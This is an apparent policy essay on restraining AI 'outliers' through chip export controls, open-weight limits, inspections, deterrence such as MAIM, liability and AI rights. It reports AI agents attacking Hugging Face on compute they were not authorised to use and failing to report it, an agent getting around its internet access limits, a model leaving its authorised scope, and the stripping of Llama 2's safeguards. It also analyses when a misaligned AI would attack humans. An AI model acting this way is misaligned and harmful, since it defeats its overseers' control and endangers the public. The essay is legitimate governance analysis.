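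President Trump revoked the reporting order in January 2025, but export controls have lasted longer. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have responded by renting chips in other countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that these rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

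In November 2026, the US Commerce Department tried to close this gap. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran must now identify their end users. The department also added licence requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies that sell synthetic DNA make similar customer checks. If data centres everywhere made them too, a rogue AI system would also find it harder to rent computers for copies of itself.

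The new rule may already be slowing Chinese developers. Fraza's *США обмежують доступ китайських компаній до обчислювальних потужностей для ШІ*, a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, says that Z.AI may have to postpone its next leading model, GLM-5.5, from late 2026 to early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between releases of its large models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips. These forecasts come from unnamed sources, but they fit the view of Sastry and colleagues that chip controls may affect when a capability spreads rather than whether it does.

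Sastry and colleagues concede several other limits. Chips are harder for border guards to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. A country that cannot buy chips has a stronger reason to make its own, and once it does, the seller loses its influence. Progress in hardware and software also makes any given ability cheaper. If the cost fell by two-thirds every year, a $100 million training run would cost about $1.2 million after four years. Some narrow models, including ones that could help design pathogens, may need too few chips for a regulator to notice.

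### Models that anyone can download

Published weights are a more basic problem for chip controls, because anyone who downloads them gets the result of a training run without paying for it and needs only enough chips to run the model. Nuclear technology has no close parallel, since a group that steals a bomb design still needs uranium.

| | Weapons-grade uranium | Advanced AI chips | Model weights |
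|---|---|---|---|
| How to get more | Enrich it in a specialised plant | Buy them from one of a few makers | Copy a file |
| How inspectors can find it | Radiation and chemical traces | Serial numbers and electricity use | No reliable way once copies spread |
| How much is dangerous | 25 kg of uranium-235, by the IAEA's measure | No agreed number | One copy, if the model is dangerous |

The developer's safeguards may not last either. Sastry and colleagues describe how researchers used $200 and a single chip to remove the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published. The model then answered most harmful requests.

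How long a government can deny a capability to outliers therefore depends partly on how quickly open-weight models, those with published weights, catch up with closed ones. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong essay, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so the true lag could be closer to eight months. Both figures are averages over many skills, and a particular dangerous skill might reach open models earlier or later than the average.

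Even a four-month delay can help if defenders use the time. Suppose a new closed model can find flaws in widely used software, and companies with access to it repair 20% of the remaining flaws each month. After four months, 41% of the flaws would remain for someone with an open-weight model to exploit, and after eight months, 17%. Defenders can do less in biology, because nobody can repair the human body in advance, and four months is a short time to develop and distribute a vaccine.

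American policy on open-weight models is mostly about dependence on China. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found no general ban as of October. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and that ordinary tests might miss differences in how they behave. The administration has considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). This would apply to companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on the Chinese model Qwen. A disclosure rule might change which models companies buy, but criminals would ignore it.

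China has proposed restricting AI models before they are published. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes an October draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export controls and ban the export of 14 of them outright. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 concern AI. The thresholds for models include 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters (the learned numbers in a model), and a place in the world's top ten. Foreigners could still use certain Chinese AI services through websites and apps. GLM-5.5, at about three trillion parameters, would exceed the size threshold, so Chinese rules as well as American ones could delay its release abroad.

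Chinese companies began restricting their AI models before the proposed export ban was final. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive hacking abilities. These decisions can't affect copies that people already have. Ding and Anderson also cite the security company CrowdStrike's finding that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

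Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The last chokepoint a government can rely on is the developer's decision to publish. If only one government restricts that decision, a developer in another country can still release a similar model.

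### Guarding weights and restricting release

Keeping nuclear physics secret gained the Allies little time, partly because other scientists could make the same discoveries. Keeping an AI model's weights secret is more likely to work, because a rival with the same ideas would still have to steal the weights or train its own model.

Several nuclear safeguards against insiders would suit an AI company. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda recommends extending the principle of vetting nuclear personnel to people who run powerful AI systems in sensitive settings. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to consent before a risky training run, much as two officers must turn their keys to launch a missile. A company could apply the same rule to copying a model's weights, so that no employee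 could take them alone.

However, a rival can learn from a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Fraza reports that Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation campaigns, and that Chinese companies denied some of the accusations. Anthropic has since made it harder for users to extract Claude's reasoning, according to Zhou. A company that sells access to its model can slow distillation but can't fully prevent it, because customers need to see the model's answers.

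Restricting who can use a model protects against both distillation and misuse. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In mid-November, Ding and Anderson reported that Anthropic still had not released it generally and was offering it for defensive work. This has given defenders a head start of more than seven months over the public, although other developers may have built models with similar abilities since April.

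OpenAI restricted the hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra instead of the whole model. In September 2026, it rated Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework and one that none of its earlier models had received. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full hacking functions to a small group of testers. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

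OpenAI's approach lets far more people benefit from the model, but it depends on the refusals working against users who try to get around them. Anthropic's approach is safer in that respect, but it withholds Mythos Preview from people who would use it harmlessly. Both companies also have to decide which defenders deserve access. A small hospital may need help with its software more than a large bank does but be less likely to have a relationship with an AI company.

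Vetting customers and locking up weights can keep outsiders from misusing a model, but neither protects against the model itself. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack came from a model that OpenAI had not released, so a company also has to contain the copies it runs.

### Inspecting AI companies

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI systems. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also backed the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Hatz found that most studies of an "IAEA for AI" emphasise its difficulties. AI changes quickly, private companies build most of it, and inspectors would have to monitor software instead of a physical material. Countries also disagree about the danger, and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules.

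Panda argues that compute can't be treated like fissile material. The IAEA can specify how much uranium might be enough for a bomb because physics sets the amount. Nobody can specify a dangerous amount of compute in the same way, because a model's abilities also depend on its data, design and training methods.

Nuclear inspectors look for missing material, but a company can misuse chips without moving them. Suppose a company runs a million of the chips in the earlier calculation all year, or about 8.8 billion chip-hours. A secret training run of 10^26 operations would take 94 million chip-hours, about 1% of the total. An inspector who could measure the company's chip use only to within 1% might miss that run. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem at large plutonium plants.

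Inspectors could reduce this problem by checking what the chips are doing. Sastry and colleagues suggest that hardware or software might one day report whether a computation complied with the rules without revealing anything else about it. They think monitoring with current methods would probably be too intrusive for rival countries to accept. Hatz describes a more optimistic study by Mauricio Baker, who argues that verification could be about as manageable as it has been for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments develop the methods in advance.

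A register of chips could also make some violations easier to recognise. If owners had to register every large data centre, an unregistered one could be a "red light", like the unauthorised uranium mine in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. This would help against a secret project, but inspectors could not use the register to tell whether a model in a registered data centre was safe.

Outside experts working within AI companies could examine the models directly. Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for embedded third-party evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment.

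Embedded evaluators should understand the work better than the bored inspectors the 1946 consultants feared. They would also be present before an incident, whereas METR and Redwood Research came to OpenAI only after the Hugging Face attack. How much they could prevent would depend on whether they could choose what to examine, see models before release, and publish bad news without the company's permission. A company that volunteers for inspection can also end it, and North Korea ended its inspections even though it had signed a treaty.

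State laws create some binding duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. They must also disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to register with the state and report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. Such a deadline works only if the company notices the incident, and OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack only after it was over.

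### Restraint by scientists and companies

AI researchers have issued public warnings, as nuclear physicists and biologists did. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement placed this risk "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*).

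The statement did not ask its signatories to do anything in particular. Two months earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading company announced that it would comply. Paul Berg's 1974 letter was equally specific, but its signatories were giving up experiments of their own, and other laboratories complied.

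The pace of AI development became a central issue again in 2026, with an open letter in July titled *Pacing the Frontier* and then Amodei's essay. By then, some companies had begun to pause parts of their work:

- OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.
- Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August.
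- In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved the use of tools. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

These pauses delayed the companies' work and probably cost them money, so they are better evidence of restraint than signatures. But each company was mainly responding to failures in its own systems. The biologists at Asilomar agreed on how to resume, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for itself when to restart.

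A company that pauses alone also risks losing its lead. If open-weight models are four months behind, a two-week pause uses up about an eighth of that lead, and a four-month pause could use up all of it. The lead over another closed developer may be shorter. AI companies could try to agree on a joint pause, as the biologists did in 1974, but such an agreement between competitors might conflict with competition law unless a government approved it.

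Not every company wants to slow down. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Berg thought commercial interests would make another Asilomar difficult, and AI companies have far more money at stake than university biologists did.

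The 1945 Franck Report could only advise the government that controlled the bomb, and its signatories had little to gain commercially. The heads of AI companies can stop their own projects, so their warnings carry more practical weight. But they also profit from those projects, which gives outsiders a reason to ask whether a proposed rule would protect the public or keep smaller competitors out.

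On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and that nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Asilomar rules were also voluntary at first, but within about a year the National Institutes of Health had made similar rules a condition of its grants. A company that ignores the accord faces no comparable penalty.

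Biologists and AI developers have also begun to work together more directly. In April 2026, more than 100 experts met at Asilomar to discuss how AI might affect nuclear and biological weapons. Herzog and colleagues write that the meeting launched an "Asilomar Process" to develop practical safeguards. They want a standing forum because AI companies often discover a dangerous ability before governments do, while weapons experts can better judge whether it matters. Such a forum could help well-meaning developers avoid mistakes, but it has no power over anyone who doesn't take part.

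### Objections to non-proliferation for AI

Klyman and Piliero argue that AI is too different from nuclear technology for governments to prevent its spread. The same system can help develop a drug or a nerve agent, and no equivalent of weapons-grade enrichment separates peaceful from harmful use. Private companies also lead the field, having built 51 notable models in 2023, while governments built two. Klyman and Piliero would focus on restraining behaviour, as the United States and China did in 2015 when they pledged not to steal intellectual property by hacking. They also recommend that companies assess the risks of advanced models in secure facilities before release.

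They contrast AI with nuclear technology too sharply, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. Private ownership is not a decisive objection either, because governments regulate private airlines and drug companies. A more serious weakness for stopping outliers is that promises between governments do not restrain a person who wants to cause a catastrophe or an AI system that ignores its instructions. The proposed risk assessments would help more, because they could reveal a dangerous ability before an outlier had access to it.

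Experts at a Federation of American Scientists meeting in February 2026 also doubted that governments could build a complete non-proliferation system for AI. Some thought small agreements, voluntary commitments and regular contact between experts were plausible places to start. These steps are easier to achieve, but slow progress is a disadvantage when open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months.

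Another objection is that non-proliferation concentrates power. If only a few companies or countries may build advanced AI, everyone else has to trust them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that relying on a few models creates single points of failure, because a flaw in one model would affect everyone who uses it. Sastry and colleagues themselves list centralised power as a risk of controlling compute. An insider who misused the controls could do more damage than the outliers they were meant to stop.

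Sastry and colleagues propose to limit this danger by exempting small-scale computing from the rules, reviewing the rules regularly, and protecting companies and citizens through courts, whistleblower laws and public reports. These safeguards address abuse within a country better than inequality between countries. To address that inequality, Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", modelled on the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s. Participating countries would regulate their own leading AI developers and share the benefits of AI widely, while denying chips and other essential inputs to countries that stayed out.

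Panda doubts that a bargain between countries with advanced AI and those without it will be easy to find. Countries without it could point out that the nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament and still have their weapons. Many already get some of AI's benefits by downloading and adapting open-weight models. Restricting those models would replace the access they have now with a promise of access later.

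Developers could reduce this loss by removing dangerous abilities before publishing a model, as Tencent and Moonshot have tried to do with hacking. How much this helps depends on how hard the abilities are to put back. Making Llama 2 stop refusing requests cost $200, but the model could already answer them. Training a model in a skill it lacks should take more data and expertise, which a lone outlier is less likely to have than a government.

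## Defence, deterrence and bargaining with AI systems that have conflicting goals

Controls on chips and model weights can delay an outlier, but open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Governments therefore have to plan for a dangerous person who gets a capable AI system, or for a capable system that is itself the outlier. They can make society harder to damage, threaten retaliation, trace harm to whoever caused it, or give AI systems a reason to cooperate. Threats, liability and bargains work only if the outlier has something to lose or gain.

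### Making society harder to damage

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience rather than new restrictions on AI companies. They are responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly but thinks its dangers may justify banning the sale of some products.

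Resilience against hackers means patching software, paying outsiders to report flaws and keeping backups. In 2017, malicious software wiped computers across the shipping company Maersk and destroyed nearly every copy of the data that controlled access to its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the machine, and Maersk used it to rebuild. Companies can get the same protection deliberately by keeping a backup offline.

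To defend against a pathogen attack, laboratories can test sewage for unfamiliar viruses, which may reveal an outbreak before many patients reach a hospital. Governments can also pay factories to stay ready to make vaccines. Neither measure requires knowing who the attacker is or which AI model helped.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience to non-proliferation partly because non-proliferation relies on a single chokepoint. If one breakthrough made capable models much cheaper to train, non-proliferation controls would fail, and a society that had relied on them would suffer more. They also object that the controls restrict companies and users who have done nothing wrong, and that governments would have to keep tightening them. A government that began by reviewing new models might go on to license open-weight models and restrict where AI researchers can move.

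One historical example is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later governments undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Another example is programs that find software flaws automatically, which have outperformed people for years. Anyone can download them, yet they have mainly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems.

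Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that the change will be painless. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites, and AI might give attackers a similar advantage for a while. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, so restricting access to the most advanced models might help in the short run. Even if resilience is the better policy, it might not happen, because it requires legislators, agencies and businesses to work together. The American government is bad at coordinating that kind of work, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by decree.

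The two approaches overlap more than the essay suggests. Its proposals for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which also deny attackers something they need. The disagreement is largely about whether to restrict the AI model or the materials.

Resilience fails when harm spreads faster than anyone can respond. Suppose health officials detect an engineered virus when 1,000 people have caught it, and the total doubles every three days. After 60 days, the total would be about a billion. The first COVID-19 vaccines took almost 11 months to develop and approve, and an international programme now aims to cut that to 100 days, which would still be too late. If closures and masks slowed the doubling time to ten days, the total would be about a million on day 100. If sewage tests had also detected the virus at 100 infections, the total on day 100 would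 be about 100,000. Early detection and measures that slow the spread therefore matter as much as fast vaccines.

Some attacks would leave nobody able to respond. A hospital can restore its records from a backup after an attack, but a government that has lost control of its communications and power supply to a hostile AI may not be able to organise a recovery.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

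*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence between states called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name is based on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals would act because the project could give one state power over all the others if it succeeded, and would endanger every country if its builders lost control of the AI. Sabotage could begin with spying and secret tampering, then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally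 to bombing.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks, much as analysts of nuclear deterrence described the Cold War without calling for nuclear war. States can already carry out cyberattacks, and the authors hope the threat of sabotage will discourage dangerous projects without anyone having to act on it. They contrast this with proposals for one country to seize a monopoly on superintelligence, or for someone to use advanced AI to destroy all the world's AI chips before anyone loses control.

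Critics object that the trigger for an attack is unclear. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a company can move towards superintelligence gradually, using data centres that also serve ordinary customers. Suppose ten projects a year are large enough to alarm a rival state, only one is a real bid for dominance, and the rival's spies judge each project correctly 90% of the time. On average, they would flag 0.9 dangerous projects and 0.9 harmless ones a year, so half of the resulting attacks would be mistakes.

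Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose AI-assisted inspections to show rivals that a project is harmless. Inspections would reduce mistakes, but inspectors would also learn where a data centre was vulnerable. Negotiators in 1946 worried about the same problem with inspecting nuclear plants. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites, says it identifies the changes needed to meet the conditions for deterrence.

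Sabotage could also start a war, since a state whose power stations fail might think an invasion is about to follow. One proposal is for rivals to understand in advance how each would respond, and to build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. However, governments may be more willing to launch attacks that they expect to kill fewer people.

A state could also hide its project. Spies and insiders can find many secret projects, but this becomes harder if developers need fewer chips or can spread the work over many small sites.

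Even if MAIM worked perfectly between states, it would do little about a terrorist who had downloaded an open-weight model. The terrorist has no large project to sabotage and no territory to defend, and may expect to die anyway. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy deals with terrorists separately, by keeping chips, weights and dangerous capabilities away from them.

Threats may not deter a rogue AI. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that an AI system that already expects people to delete it has no reason to fear punishment, because punishment can't make its position worse. Defenders could still attack the computers it runs on, but threatening to do so would not change its plans.

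### Finding out which AI did it

The law deters people partly by making them pay for the harm they cause, but victims first have to find out who caused it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 that lets an AI agent speed up its internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and brings in some small open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

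An agent identifier would solve part of this problem by connecting an AI system's actions to a person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity and compare it to the rules that make banks check who their customers are. Criminals would try to remove or forge identifiers, so the protection would depend on websites and other services refusing agents without a valid one.

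Identifying the person behind an AI agent may not be enough to deter harm. The owner may be bankrupt or abroad, or may have taken every reasonable precaution. If a shop assistant murders someone, the law punishes the assistant, because the shop often could not have known what the assistant was planning. Arbel and colleagues want the law to influence AI agents directly too. Their argument requires only that AI systems pursue goals and respond to penalties, not that they are conscious.

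Deterring AI systems requires "thick" identity, which means working out which copies and systems pursue the same goals. Identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrate the difficulty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes will not deter Betty. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, Anna may confess to protect Betty, so a court has to punish both. Two copies of an AI model could likewise have separate goals or a shared one.

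Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could own property and sign contracts, and people it harmed could sue it. Every legal act, such as signing a contract or selling property, would need a digital certificate unique to the company. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI systems.

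An A-corp's managers would have a reason to work out which AI systems shared goals, so regulators would not have to. An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve almost anything, and the A-corp would hold both. If a manager shared control with a system that had different goals, that system might spend the company's money on its own goals. Arbel and colleagues expect careless A-corps to go out of business. They expect each remaining A-corp to behave like a single agent and to avoid lawsuits, because paying damages would reduce what it could achieve.

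The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, on the grounds that they would be useful mainly for crime. Such businesses might also register wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could make compliance a condition of access to American customers and computing power.

Liability is also a weak deterrent when a company can do more damage than it can pay for. Suppose an A-corp has $1 million and could make $200,000 from a reckless project that would cause $5 million of harm. If it has a 10% chance of being caught, its expected loss is only $100,000, so the project is still profitable. If the law required it to hold $5 million in assets, the expected loss would be $500,000, and the project would lose money.

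The certificate controls only acts that need legal recognition, so it wouldn't stop an AI from breaking into a server. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers without paying for them. An A-corp that wants to stay in business may avoid fraud to protect its assets, but a rogue AI could get what it needs by stealing.

### Trading with a misaligned AI

Salib and Goldstein argue that rights could make even a misaligned AI prefer peace. They consider future systems of roughly human ability that plan strategically and have some chance of escaping control. Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. The owner can delete or retrain it, and the police would help if it resisted. The AI and people therefore each have a reason to disable the other first.

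The table gives illustrative payoffs from Salib and Goldstein, who treat all AI systems as one player and all people as the other. Each payoff measures how well a player achieves its goals.

| | People hold back | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI holds back** | AI 3,000, people 3,000 | AI 0, people 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | AI 5,000, people 0 | AI 1,000, people 1,000 |

If people hold back, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Whatever people do, the AI does better by attacking. The same is true for people, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

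People could promise not to delete AI systems while still requiring them to work. In one version, an AI that obeys gets a payoff of 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI prefers this to fighting for 1,000, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But the arrangement would fail if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, because there would not be enough to give the AI more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. People might also break the promise once keeping it became burdensome, and the AI would know this.

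Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small trades, such as computing time in return for a vaccine design. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful attack would be worth to the attacker.

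After 2,000 trades, peace is worth 6,000 to each side. If 6,000 replaces 3,000 in the table, both the AI and people do better by trading than by attacking, as long as each expects the other to trade.

Trust still matters, because an AI that expects an attack does better by attacking too. In a simplified version where each side chooses once, let q be the AI's estimate of the chance that people will attack. Trading is worth 6,000 × (1 − q) on average, and attacking is worth 5,000 × (1 − q) + 1,000 × q, so trading is better only if q is below 50%. If peace were worth 5,001 instead of 6,000, q would have to be below about 0.1%. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs rights would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

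Their calculation also assumes that trade can continue for long enough. They leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed, but that is not always true. Suppose that between any two trades there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a government abolishes the AI's rights. The AI can then expect only about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000, so attacking is better. Trading is better only if the chance is below about 1 in 1,667. If each trade were worth more, trading could still be better at a higher chance.

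There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Europe's great powers traded heavily with one another before 1914 and still went to war.

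People must also have something to offer an AI that is better than they are at everything, and whether they do depends partly on what the AI lacks. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do it because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI with too few chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save the chips for work it values more. If it were short of energy instead, people would be competing with it for that energy, and it might do better by letting them starve.

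### An outlier with nothing to trade

An AI that wants to find prime numbers can trade with humans, for example by providing vaccines in exchange for computing time. But if an AI's main goal is to kill everyone, peace would only give it time and money to prepare, so granting it property rights would make it more dangerous.

Human history gives little reason to expect that legal rights would restrain every AI system with conflicting goals. Aum Shinrikyo could own property, make contracts and go to court. These rights give most people a reason to keep the peace, but they did not change the cult's aims, and it used its wealth to pay for weapons.

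Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. They would bar AI systems from improving their own abilities without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence. AI systems might also have to report how they used their computing power and share copies of their weights. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI become uncontrollable, since the violation might not have caused any harm yet. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems the right to copy themselves freely and any general right to privacy. Fines would not deter an outlier, but the reports and weights could help investigators find it.

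They argue that where rights make any difference, they are more likely to reduce the danger than increase it. A weak AI can't do much with rights, and a sufficiently powerful one would win with or without them. An AI in between would attack anyway if it had no rights, so they think granting rights would at worst delay the conflict, unless the AI used the time to become too powerful to stop.

This argument assumes that conflict is practically certain unless AI systems have rights. Investigators found no lasting hostile goal in the agents behind the 2026 incidents. If most future systems are like those agents, rights would prevent few wars and mainly give resources to the few that do have such goals. The case for rights is stronger if developers build many systems with lasting goals of their own.

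Even then, the benefit depends on how many systems accept the bargain. Suppose there are 100 misaligned AI systems, each with an independent 5% chance of attacking in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year is over 99%. If granting rights persuades 90 of them not to attack and does not change the other ten, the chance falls to 40%. If it persuades 99, the chance falls to 5%. That is a large improvement, but a 5% chance every year is still far too high if one attack could be catastrophic.

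### Whether other AI systems would help stop it

AI systems that own property and have contracts might help police a rogue one, since an attack that closed the courts or cut off the power would hurt them too. Salib and Goldstein's model can't show whether they would help, because it treats all AI systems as one player.

Each system would also have a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose an attack would cost each of 1,000 A-corps $10,000, for a total of $10 million, and any one of them could prevent it by spending $50,000. None would do so alone, although the group would save far more than $50,000. A government could solve this by offering a $100,000 reward, much as software companies pay people who report flaws.

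A reward might not work on systems that share the outlier's goals. Salib and Goldstein note that copies that have identical goals and can coordinate may be best understood as a single decision-maker. An A-corp run by copies of the outlier might therefore give up the reward and help with the attack.

The Hugging Face attack is a discouraging precedent because no agent is known to have reported it. But those agents had no property to lose and no reward for reporting the attack, and they hoped to use what it revealed to complete their own tasks. Researchers could stage a similar attack with agents that would lose money if it went ahead and earn money by reporting it. They would need to include both copies of the attacking model and unrelated models, to find out whether a shared disposition affects reporting more than money does.
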